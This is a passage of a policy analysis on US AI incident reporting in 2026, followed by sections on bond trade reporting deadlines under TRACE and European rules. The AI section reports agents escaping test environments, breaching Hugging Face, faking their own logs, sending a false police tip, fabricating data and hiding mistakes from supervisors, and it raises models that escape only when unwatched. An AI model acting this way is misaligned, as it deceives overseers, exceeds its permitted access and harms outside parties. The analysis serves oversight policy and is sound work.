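The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process through which AI companies would give federal officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

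A single reporting channel would be somewhat useful even without a legal duty to report. OpenAI's email to a public inbox suggests that a company may not know whom to tell, or may not try very hard to find out. Naming a recipient would remove the excuse of not knowing, and might also shorten the use delay because the right office would get the message directly.

On 3 December the task force met executives from six companies and agreed deadlines for carrying out the accord, which originally had none. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company must form safety teams, hire external auditors, draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and publish a process for stopping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 independent board committees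 must have met to review compliance, and minimum internal standards must be in place.

None of the listed deadlines is for reporting an incident to the government. The deadlines may help indirectly, because a company with better monitoring and an outside auditor should find incidents sooner, and late discovery was the main problem with the tip. But the accord does not make clear what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

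### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

The most detailed federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's meeting. NIST is the government's standards institute, the NSA is its signals intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks and infrastructure. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

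The guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because somebody fed it malicious instructions. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not harm anyone outside the company. The guidance defines near misses as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

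In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for cases where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". An agent that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone would not have fitted clearly into either. The October definition drops harm as a condition. It would cover the Hugging Face breach without any argument about whether the breach caused deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and would probably have covered the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an OpenAI server.

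The visa applications also look like a control incident, as Hoefer argues, because the model was told to work in a practice environment and crossed into a real one. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and perform them on live pages, and had banned destructive submissions but not forms in general. That ban arguably implied a ban on lying to the police, which would bring the tip under the "implicit" part of the definition. But the model also arguably did roughly what a badly designed test required. It is also unclear whether a spam-filtered message is "significant", and the guidance leaves severity scores to future work. Two honest companies could therefore easily report the same event differently.

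Three of the ten practices deal with reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes and strengthen containment before work resumes. These requests address problems that have already occurred at OpenAI, whose agents faked parts of their own logs and broke out again a day after testing resumed.

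For detection, the guidance recommends that companies monitor for unexpected activity, check that their monitors work, and set up a way for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them. It also recommends restricting agents' network access, where possible, to a list of approved destinations. A test that sent a model to random web pages could hardly have met that recommendation, and a stricter list might have prevented the tip.

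### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days.

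The bill uses the same name for a reportable event as California's SB 53 but a much wider definition. Three of its four triggers require no harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke it
- loss of control of a model

The bill would very likely have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because it drops California's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. The bill does not make clear whether "loss of control" includes every escape from a test environment, and a model that submits a web form its instructions did not forbid may not qualify.

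The bill's reporting scheme has other weaknesses. A report need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use; later regulations would set any further requirements. The office that receives the reports would have no power to demand documents or testimony and no duty to pass the reports on, and the bill provides no money to run it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but only the independent bodies that assess the largest developers, perhaps five companies, would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary. The bill would therefore get reports filed sooner but do little to ensure that the government uses them promptly.

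One objection is that a developer required to report every escape can reduce the number of reports in two ways. It can train models that don't try to escape, or it can end up, perhaps unintentionally, with models that try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports in either case. The reporting trigger for deception outside tests partly answers this objection, provided that the developer detects the deception.

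The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of strong reporting rules would gain a better definition and one national deadline, but the bill does not provide for the state laws to revive if a court later struck down the federal duties. The bill has not become law. On 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

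### What binds companies now

Congress passed a general law on reporting cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In July 2026 CISA expected to complete the detailed rule by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but on 10 November it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). More than four years after the law passed, the duty to report has not begun. When it does, it will fall mainly on the organisations that are attacked, so an AI developer whose agent attacked somebody else may have nothing to report.

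The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already compel companies to provide documents and testimony. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC is relying on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena can obtain far more information than an incident report would contain, but the agency must first know or suspect that there is something to ask about.

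| Measure | What it says about incidents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Controls, audits and reviews | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand, October | Disclose immediately and remedy harm | No statute behind it |
| Emil Michael's reporting process | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | In design when assigned on 15 October |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, 16 October | Notify government; share near misses | Voluntary |
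| Advice on leniency, November | At least 12 months of flexibility for good-faith reporters | Recommendation to agencies |
| Deadlines under the accord, 3 December | Auditors, internal controls and board committees | Company pledges |
| CIRCIA, 2022 | 72 hours for cyber incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Statute, but the rule is not final |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | 72 hours for critical safety incidents | Bill |
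| FTC subpoenas | Documents and testimony | Compulsory for the recipients |

### The dispute over safe harbour

In November the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a summary of a CSIS newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

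The advice is a limited form of safe harbour and may not cover AI developers. The task force was writing about companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Hugging Face would fit that description, but OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, might not. The advice is also addressed to federal agencies, so it gives no protection against private lawsuits or state prosecutors.

The case for extending it to developers begins with what a useful report contains: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find the same details valuable. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence will have lawyers remove the most informative parts, or will wait until it is sure of every fact. Early reports suffer most, because the company knows least when it writes them and is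 most likely to get something wrong.

Recent events give companies some reason to be cautious about reporting incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The FTC is requesting documents about safety incidents from the companies that have published accounts of them. Neither agency has acted improperly, but other developers will probably consider these cases when deciding whether to report a near miss voluntarily.

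However, the threat of penalties is one of the few reasons a company has to spend money on preventing incidents. If reporting an incident lets it avoid penalties, it may treat reporting as a cheaper substitute for better controls. Victims could also lose evidence. Someone harmed by an agent usually cannot see the developer's logs, so if the law keeps the report out of court, they may be unable to get the best account of what happened.

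That loss would be small, because there is little deterrence now. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that when agents act by themselves it is hard to identify who is responsible. They write that the companies mostly bear no responsibility. This weakens the argument about deterrence, but it also weakens the case for safe harbour, since immunity from a penalty that hardly exists offers little incentive. The FTC's investigations may change the strength of both arguments.

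There is also little evidence so far that fear of punishment caused the delays. Such fear would not explain why Anthropic took more than nine weeks to notice the tip, unless the company had avoided looking. In the Australian case, OpenAI said it had been waiting to complete its investigation. It may have waited partly as a legal precaution, but ordinary reluctance to send an unfinished report would cause the same delay.

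A rule that treated penalties and evidence separately would resolve much of the disagreement. A regulator could promise a lower fine to a company that sends a preliminary report within, say, three days of discovery, while keeping the logs and facts available to investigators and courts. US aviation has a broadly similar system. Staff who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss are usually safe from discipline, but a separate body with subpoena powers investigates crashes. GovAI's proposal to require developers to plan and carry out repairs in return for protection would also preserve some deterrence.

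The safe harbour should also depend on whether a company looks for incidents. If the clock starts only at discovery, a company that finds an incident in ten weeks gets the same treatment as one that finds it in an hour. Shrinking the discount as the detection delay grows, or limiting it to companies with adequate monitoring, would reward companies for looking, which was missing in Philadelphia. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, which is difficult, though the federal guidance offers a starting point.

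Companies must also trust whoever receives their reports. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, is one of the bodies behind the guidance. In early November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The White House also negotiates with these companies over the accord and has praised them for signing it.

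A close connection could speed up the response to a real emergency. But a company out of favour might fear that a candid report would be used against it, and the public might suspect that officials had gone easy on a company they favoured. Unlike voluntary guidance, a statute could fix who may see the reports and for what purpose, which would reassure both the company and the public.

### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

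Companies can also publish incidents themselves. On 16 September, before the accord and the federal guidance, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting "misalignment", cases where an AI system's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a way for users to report such behaviour. OpenAI launched it with six incidents of its own, in which agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid mistakes from their human supervisors.

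Unlike the legal schemes, this one covers behaviour that caused little or no measurable harm, and anybody can read the results. SB 53 largely ignores such behaviour, and reports to California are confidential. OpenAI argued that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. Anthropic's October report is part of a similar effort, and the company says it wants to publish such accounts more often than its risk reports, which appear every three to six months.

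But the company decides what to disclose and when, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. The disclosures are also slow. OpenAI's six incidents came from the previous six months, and at least one occurred while GPT-5.6 Sol was still in development. OpenAI was already selling that model in July, so the public probably learned of the incident about two months or more after it happened.

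## How US bond trades are published within 15 minutes

The AI laws and bills described so far mostly give companies days to report an incident. US bond dealers have 15 minutes to report a trade to the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which publishes the price as soon as they do. TRACE started in July 2002 and belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for brokers and dealers overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Investors now pay less to trade bonds than they did before TRACE, and economists attribute part of the saving to publication. There is much less evidence that speed itself matters, and an attempt to cut the deadline to one minute failed in 2025.

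### What dealers report and what the public sees

FINRA's *6730. Transaction Reporting*, the rule that governs TRACE, requires every member firm that is a party to a trade to report it. When two members trade with each other, both report, so FINRA can compare the two reports. When a member trades with a customer, only the member reports. A firm can hire someone else to send its reports but remains responsible for them.

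Each report identifies the bond and gives the price, amount, time, settlement date and any commission. It also records whether the firm bought or sold, who the other party was, and whether the firm traded for itself or as an agent. Extra codes mark unusual trades, such as a basket of at least ten bonds sold for a single price.

The 15 minutes start at the "time of execution", which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-30* (2016) explains as the "meeting of the minds" on terms such as price and quantity. If a trader agrees a price by telephone at 10:00 and starts typing in the details at 10:09, the firm has six minutes left. TRACE is open from 8:00 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. Eastern Time, and firms report overnight trades within 15 minutes of the next opening. FINRA marks reports that miss the deadline as late, and may treat a pattern of them as a breach of its conduct rules.

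Firms must report trades in corporate bonds and several other types of debt within 15 minutes. Since 2015, they have also had to report "as soon as practicable". They may not program their systems to hold reports back until the deadline is near. They have 60 minutes for US Treasury securities and usually until the end of the day for foreign government bonds.

FINRA publishes the price and size of a corporate bond trade as soon as it receives the report, but hides the exact size of very large trades. The cutoff depends on the bond's credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. It is $5 million for investment-grade bonds (rated BBB- or better) and $1 million for riskier high-yield bonds (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019, *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*). If a dealer buys $40 million of an investment-grade bond, the public sees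 the price but learns only that the amount exceeded $5 million. As of 2018, FINRA released the full amount six months later.

The cap protects a dealer who still has to resell the bonds, while FINRA still sees the real size at once. European rules have dealt with the same problem by delaying publication, sometimes for weeks.

### From 75 minutes to 15

Before 2002 the public could see dealers' prices for only about 50 high-yield bonds. SEC chair Arthur Levitt predicted in 1999 that publishing prices would increase trading and perhaps bring dealers new business. Dealers expected the opposite, especially for risky and rarely traded bonds. They argued that smaller profits would give them less reason to hold such bonds in inventory, and that small firms would struggle with the cost of compliance.

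FINRA, then called the National Association of Securities Dealers, responded by phasing in publication. Dealers had to report trades in all eligible bonds from the first day, but the association initially published only some of those trades. It added groups of bonds over the next two and a half years and shortened the reporting deadline in steps. Asquith and colleagues give the dates.

| Date | Deadline for dealers | Change in what the public saw |
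|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2002 | 75 minutes | Investment-grade issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 high-yield bonds |
| 3 March 2003 | 75 minutes | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or better |
| 14 April 2003 | 75 minutes | 120 bonds rated BBB, for an experiment |
| 1 October 2003 | 45 minutes | No new group |
| 1 October 2004 | 30 minutes | 9,558 more bonds, mostly small investment-grade issues |
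| 7 February 2005 | 30 minutes | 3,016 more bonds, mostly high-yield |
| 1 July 2005 | 15 minutes | No new group |
| 9 January 2006 | 15 minutes | End of delayed publication for some large trades |

The delays that ended in 2006 applied to trades above $1 million in high-yield bonds that changed hands less than once a day on average. The public saw these trades two business days later, or four for the lowest-rated bonds. The delays ended less than a year after high-yield bonds joined the system.

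### What publication did to trading costs

Investors pay for a trade through the spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices. This spread is hard to measure because bond dealers rarely post public quotes and the typical bond trades less than once a day.

Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2004), in *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs*, estimated it from 6.6 million trades in 16,746 bonds during 2003. They treated each price as the bond's unknown true value plus or minus a cost that depended on the size of the trade:

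log of price ≈ log of true value + Q × cost

Q is 1 when a customer buys, -1 when a customer sells and 0 when two dealers trade with each other. For trades between dealers, the model allows for a random difference instead. It estimates the cost by comparing successive trades in the same bond and adjusting for movements in the wider bond market. If one customer buys at 100.50 and another sells at 99.50 while the bond's value stays at 100, each has paid about 0.5%.

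Small investors paid the most. Buying and later selling $20,000 of a bond cost 1.38% of the price on average, against 0.54% for $200,000. Bonds with published prices cost less to trade than similar bonds without them, and costs fell when a bond's prices became public. Edwards and colleagues estimated the saving at roughly five basis points. That is only $10 on a single $20,000 purchase or sale, which cost about $138. But the public traded about $2 trillion a year in bonds whose prices were still unpublished, so the same saving on those trades would have been $1 billion a year. The researchers considered this a minimum, because many investors had not yet learned to use the data. All three worked at the SEC, which favoured publication, for at least part of the project, though their results broadly match later research from outside the agency.

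Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman report a much larger figure in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*. They compared insurance companies' trades before and after TRACE began in July 2002. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades TRACE published, and by 20% for bonds it did not yet cover. They attribute the second fall to investors using published prices to judge similar bonds. Large dealers also lost market share, which suggests that competition increased.

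The 20% figure could mean that TRACE did more good than a comparison between covered and uncovered bonds would show, or that something else was making all bonds cheaper to trade in 2002. Bessembinder and colleagues adjusted for interest-rate volatility and trading activity, but a before-and-after comparison cannot fully rule out the second explanation. When Asquith and colleagues applied their own method to insurers' trades, they found no evidence that the launch had changed costs or activity for the first group of bonds. The 50% figure is therefore best read as a high estimate for one group of sophisticated investors.

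The 120 BBB bonds of April 2003 allowed a cleaner test, which the dealers' association commissioned from Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri. They paired each of 90 actively traded bonds with a similar bond, matched on industry, age, time to maturity and number of trades per day. The association published trades in the 90 bonds but not in their matches. The other 30 bonds traded rarely. According to the abstract in FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies*, spreads on the newly published bonds fell relative to the others, except on very large trades. Publication did not increase trading volume. It also showed no effect on spreads for rarely traded bonds, perhaps because a month-old price helps an investor bargain much less than yesterday's price does.

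### Did high-yield trading really fall by 71%?

Those three studies largely missed the last groups of bonds to have their trades published, which included most high-yield issues. Asquith and colleagues covered them, using records that FINRA had collected but not published at the time. They first circulated their paper in 2013, and the figures here come from the April 2019 version. For each group, they compared the 90 days before its trades began to be published with the 90 days after, and subtracted the change over the same period in bonds whose publication status stayed the same.

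The study measured trading costs using round trips, in which a dealer buys a quantity of a bond and sells the same quantity within seven days. The average round trip became $241 cheaper, a fall of 18.5%. For the final, mostly high-yield group of bonds, the saving was $924, or 22.9%. The saving remained when the study used different comparison bonds and allowed for different trends. The estimated saving across the whole market was about $600 million a year. Round trips made up only 37% of the trades around the publication dates, so this estimate assumes that other trades became cheaper to the same degree.

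The paper's most striking number is a 71.1% fall in the number of trades in the high-yield group. The volume of bonds traded did not change significantly. The 71.1% estimate is also fragile. The average bond in the group traded 0.332 times a day before trades were published and 0.315 times after, a drop of about 5%. Most of the estimated fall of 0.236 trades a day therefore comes from the comparison bonds, whose trading must have risen by about 0.22 trades a day.

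Those comparison bonds included the very large issues whose trades were published from 2002, which averaged more than 15 trades a day when TRACE began. A small percentage rise in their trading can exceed all the trading in a bond that changes hands once every three days. When Asquith and colleagues left out the very large issues, the effect shrank to 0.3% and was no longer statistically significant. When they matched bonds on size, age and maturity, the effect remained, at 42%, but the pool for that test again included the largest issues.

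If the number of trades had fallen by 71% while volume stayed the same, the average trade should have more than tripled in size, but the estimated increase was 4.3%. The measures use somewhat different samples, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap. The safer conclusion is that publication made high-yield bonds cheaper to trade without increasing trading, and may have reduced the number of small trades. TRACE's supporters had expected small investors to trade more.

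### Why costs and trading can fall together

Lower prices normally lead people to buy more, but cheaper bond trading did not lead to more trading. This may be because the customer's trading cost is also the dealer's income. If publication lowers that cost by strengthening the customer's bargaining position, dealers have less reason to trade.

Suppose a dealer usually earns $4,000 by buying a block of high-yield bonds and reselling it within a few weeks. Meanwhile, the price may fall and the dealer's money is tied up. Once buyers can see what the dealer paid, they bargain the profit down to $3,000. If the risk and financing cost the dealer $2,000, the trade still goes ahead and the customer saves $1,000. If they cost $3,500, the dealer turns the trade down. The average cost of completed trades falls, but so does their number, and the figures leave out the seller whom the dealer turned away.

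Bessembinder and Maxwell (2008), in *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, found that investors paid much smaller spreads, while employment and pay at bond dealers fell. Dealers moved some of their activity into loans and credit derivatives, which TRACE did not cover. The main complaint was that dealers had become reluctant to hold an inventory of bonds and no longer shared their research. Investors may therefore have paid less partly because they were getting a worse service.

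For the market as a whole, though, the saving looks mostly like a transfer from dealers to customers. Asquith and colleagues estimate that dealers' revenue fell by $460 million to $695 million a year, close to what customers saved, while trading volume held steady. This helps explain why dealers had not published their prices voluntarily.

These four studies compare published trades with secret ones, under deadlines of 30 to 75 minutes, so they don't measure the value of speed. FINRA has acknowledged that it knows of no study isolating the effect of the later cuts to the deadline for corporate bonds, possibly because it changed other rules at the same time. The nearest evidence comes from municipal bonds, which US states and cities issue. In January 2005 their reporting deadline went from the end of the day to 15 minutes. Research that FINRA cites found that afterwards customers' costs were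 lower and dealers were more willing to hold bonds. But another study, which Asquith and colleagues cite, found less trading in municipal bonds without insurance against default. In any case, the effect of a cut from hours to 15 minutes is weak evidence for the effect of a cut from 15 minutes to one.

### The one-minute rule

FINRA proposed that further cut in August 2022, arguing that the deadline should reflect the spread of electronic trading since 2005. Three of the 44 comments it received expressed overall support. It went ahead in January 2024 with a formal filing, published in the Federal Register, in which it analysed 37 million reports that 838 firms had made in 2022.

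Dealers sent 82.9% of trade reports within one minute, 97.6% within five and 99.4% within 15.

| Trades in 2022 | Reported within one minute | Reported within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 82.9% | 97.6% |
| By the 84 most active firms | 84.0% | 98.0% |
| By the 605 least active firms | 50.8% | 86.2% |
| In a new bond's first three days of trading | 63.1% | 88.0% |
| Divided among several customer accounts | 68.2% | 93.0% |
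| In baskets of bonds | 65.3% | 97.5% |
| In baskets of more than 1,000 bonds | 20.1% | 40.0% |
| In asset-backed securities | 51.5% | 85.1% |

Dealers also took longer to report large trades. They reported 84% of corporate bond trades below $1 million within a minute, but only 62% of those of $25 million or more. Almost every firm had some slow reports. Even among the 84 most active firms, only about a third sent at least 95% of their reports within a minute.

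The filing also contains a rough measure of how many trades might benefit from a one-minute deadline. FINRA counted the corporate bond trades made before an earlier trade in the same bond had been reported, but late enough that a one-minute deadline would have made the earlier price available. They made up only 1.6% of reports and 3.4% of the value traded.

The SEC approved the rule on 20 September 2024 with two large exceptions (Federal Register, 2024). Firms with fewer than 4,000 trades in either of the previous two years could keep the 15-minute limit. This exception covered 640 of the 838 firms but only 1.4% of trades. Manual trades, in which a person had to do something between the agreement and the report, would have a limit of 15 minutes in the first year, ten minutes in the next two years and five minutes after that.

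Faster reporting was supported mainly by investors and electronic trading firms. The fund manager Dimensional argued that it would put all investors on a more equal footing. Citadel and a trade group for electronic trading firms also wanted it but objected to the manual exception. They warned that the exception might cover most of the slow trades, and that a firm could add a manual step to gain time. FINRA replied that the rule banned deliberate delay and that it knew each firm's usual reporting times well enough to notice a change.

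The dealers' associations thought the rule would cost a great deal and achieve little. Many bond trades still happen by telephone, email or chat, and somebody then has to type in the details. A trader handling a bond for the first time may need to set it up in the firm's systems, and some large trades need a second person's approval. Small dealers said the expense could drive them out of the market, leaving customers with fewer firms to choose from. The American Securities Association, which represents some of them, challenged the rule's approval in court.

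Supporters cited the 82.9% figure as evidence that one-minute reporting was practical, while opponents said it showed that the market already had most of the benefit. The opponents' argument was stronger for simple trades. On electronic trading venues, dealers reported 81% of trades within one minute and 94% within two, so the rule would often have saved less than a minute.

### Back to 15 minutes

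FINRA never put the rule into effect. In February 2025 its chief executive, Robert Cook, announced that he had told staff not to set a start date. In *Updating TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, he cited continuing doubts about manual trades, system failures and unusually complex transactions. He planned to revise the rule to cut deadlines for manual trades by less. But in June FINRA asked to drop the shorter deadlines altogether, and the SEC agreed on 16 September. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025) describes two problems that exceptions for manual work had not solved.

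One concerned block allocations by firms that are both dealers and investment advisers. Such a firm may buy a large block of bonds and divide it among its clients' accounts, and it had to report each client's share as a separate trade. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, said one block could produce tens of thousands of reports, too many for the systems to process in a minute even without human involvement. A dealer whose advisory business was a separate company filed only one report for the same kind of trade.

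The separate reports could also mislead the public by showing thousands of small trades at a price the firm had negotiated for one large trade. FINRA now lets these firms send a single report with the total and the number of accounts. This may speed up reporting more than a stricter deadline would have, because it removes the work that caused the delay.

The other problem was that if a dealer reported a trade on time but later corrected a published detail, such as the price, FINRA marked the trade as late. Under a one-minute rule, a firm that noticed a typing error after two minutes would have been marked late for fixing it. This would have encouraged dealers to spend time checking reports before sending them, or to leave small errors uncorrected. FINRA decided to judge punctuality by the original report only. A firm could abuse this by sending a careless report on time and correcting it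 afterwards, so FINRA still needs to watch for frequent corrections.

The Healthy Markets Association, an investor group, criticized the reversal, saying that FINRA had produced no new data to justify it. The SEC answered that FINRA did not have to prove that the law required a return to 15 minutes, only that keeping that limit was consistent with the law. That answers the legal objection but doesn't show that the reversal was needed in practice. FINRA had known about slow allocations in 2024, when it reported that dealers sent 68% of allocations within one minute and 91% within three. It could have fixed allocations and corrections first and then tried a five-minute limit, but it had rejected that limit in its 2024 filing because it would speed up at most 2.4% of trades.

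The American Securities Association dropped its lawsuit in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Securities Group Drops Challenge Over One-Minute Trade Reporting*, 2025). The SEC still maintains that faster reporting makes markets fairer and more efficient, and has suggested that FINRA could revisit the deadline once the changes to allocations and corrections are in place.

This history suggests that a single deadline for all AI reports can be no shorter than the slowest and most complex reports allow. An automated count of requests to a model resembles an electronic bond trade, and a company could probably send it within minutes. An incident in which hundreds of agents act across several companies' systems is more like a basket of 1,000 bonds, except that nobody knows its contents at the start. If both fall under one deadline, regulators will have to allow enough time for the incident report or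 write so many exceptions that little of the rule remains. They would do better to set separate deadlines, ask for only a few facts in the first incident report, and let companies correct it without penalty. TRACE also shows that a fairly long maximum deadline can work well alongside a duty to report as soon as practicable, at least where computers do most of the reporting.

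## How long European rules let large bond trades stay unpublished

European regulators have mostly protected large bond trades by delaying publication. In the US, TRACE publishes the price of a large corporate bond trade immediately and hides only its exact size. From 2018, European rules allowed delays of days or weeks, and in some countries the details of individual trades never appeared. These exceptions covered so many trades that the public saw few trades promptly. The UK replaced its rules in December 2025 and the EU in March 2026. Most UK trades now appear within minutes, but those trades account for a small share of the money traded.

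### Why dealers want a delay

Suppose a pension fund sells €30 million of a company's bonds in one trade. A dealer buys the block at 100 (bond prices are percentages of face value) and hopes to resell it at 100.05, for a profit of €15,000. If the trade becomes public straight away, other traders can guess that the dealer has €30 million of bonds to sell, and they lower their bids. If that lowers the resale price by 10 basis points, to 99.95, the dealer receives €30,000 less than expected and loses €15,000 on the trade. A dealer who expects this will offer the next pension fund 99.90 instead of 100, which is €30,000 less for a block of the same size.

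How long a deferral needs to last depends on how quickly the dealer can resell the bonds. If the dealer can sell €10 million a day, a one-day delay leaves €20 million unsold when the trade is published and cuts the possible loss to €20,000. After three days the dealer has sold everything, and a longer delay gives little further protection. In a bond that few people trade, selling the block may take weeks. The dealer can also hedge by taking an opposite position in something similar, such as government bond futures, but traders who learn of the block early can move those prices too.

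Because publication is deferred, investors who buy the bonds from the dealer during those three days pay about 10 basis points more than they would if they knew about the block. In this example, deferral moves €30,000 from these buyers to the dealer and the original seller. The case for deferral therefore depends on whether dealers would otherwise refuse large trades or offer very poor prices for them.

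Deferral affects only what the public sees. Firms send regulators separate transaction reports, normally by the end of the next working day, however large the trade.

### The 2018 rules

The 2018 rules came from MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets, and its companion regulation, MiFIR. In principle, firms had to publish the price and volume of each bond trade "as close to real time as possible". In practice, a trade could qualify for deferral in three ways:

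- the bond had no liquid market, so a seller could not count on finding a buyer quickly
- the trade was large compared with the normal size in that market
- the trade exceeded a lower limit, above which immediate publication might expose a dealer to undue risk

The standard delay was two days, but national regulators could change what happened during and after it. Bakopoulou and Scheicher, in *The interplay of transparency and market liquidity for government bonds*, call the result a patchwork. Depending on the country, an investor looking for a deferred government bond trade might have found that:

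- combined figures for several trades appeared during the delay
- the volume stayed hidden for four weeks
- the volume stayed hidden for four weeks and then appeared only in a combined figure
- the trade appeared only in combined figures, indefinitely

Combined figures are much less useful than data on individual trades. An investor who learns only that twelve trades took place at an average price of 99.4 cannot tell whether a dealer charged a fair price for any one of them. Investors also had to collect the data from many providers, which published it at different levels of detail.

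The tests for liquidity and size also worked badly. The UK kept the EU rules after Brexit, and its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed them in *Improving transparency for bond and derivatives markets* (2024). Every quarter, regulators had to use past trading to decide whether each bond had a liquid market, but past trading turned out to be a poor guide to future trading. They also calculated one size threshold for all government bonds, which was too high for some and too low for others because some trade in far larger amounts.

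The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found that 85% of bond trades qualified for delayed publication, according to FIA EPTA (2020), an association of firms that trade with their own money. ESMA also found that firms delayed publishing 75% of government bond trades for four weeks or indefinitely, though they often published some combined figures in the meantime. ESMA (2020) concluded that the regime was "too complicated and not always effective".

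Industry estimates for government bonds were higher. Bakopoulou and Scheicher cite a dealers' association that found that 36% of government bond volume and 16% of corporate bond volume was published in real time. They also cite an estimate by the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), another trade group, that firms reported 54% of trades in five core EU government bond markets within 15 minutes. These figures cover different years and bonds. For example, ESMA counted bonds from issuers outside the EU, while the dealers' association did not. ESMA also had trouble measuring the use of deferrals, and in a later annual report it described significant problems in its data. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but all the official figures suggest that prompt publication was the exception.

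### The EU's new categories

The EU revised MiFIR in 2024, and the new bond rules took effect on 2 March 2026. They sort deferred trades into five categories by size and by whether the bond has a liquid market, and set a maximum delay for each. A corporate bond now counts as liquid if its issue size is at least €500 million, according to the law firm Ashurst. Once the delay ends, firms must publish each trade individually.

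| Rules | Type of trade | Latest time for the price | Latest time for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from 2 March 2026 | Medium, liquid bond | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| | Medium, illiquid bond | End of the day | End of the day |
| | Large, liquid bond | End of the next trading day | One week |
| | Large, illiquid bond | End of the second trading day | Two weeks |
| | Very large | Four weeks | Four weeks |
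| | Government bond, if the issuing state allows extra time | Six months | Six months |
| UK, from 1 December 2025 | Above the first size threshold | End of the next trading day | Same as the price |
| | Above the second threshold | Two weeks | Same as the price |
| | Above the third threshold | Three months | Same as the price |

ESMA had first proposed that the prices of large trades appear by the end of the same day. After consulting the industry, it extended the deadline by one day for liquid bonds and two days for illiquid ones.

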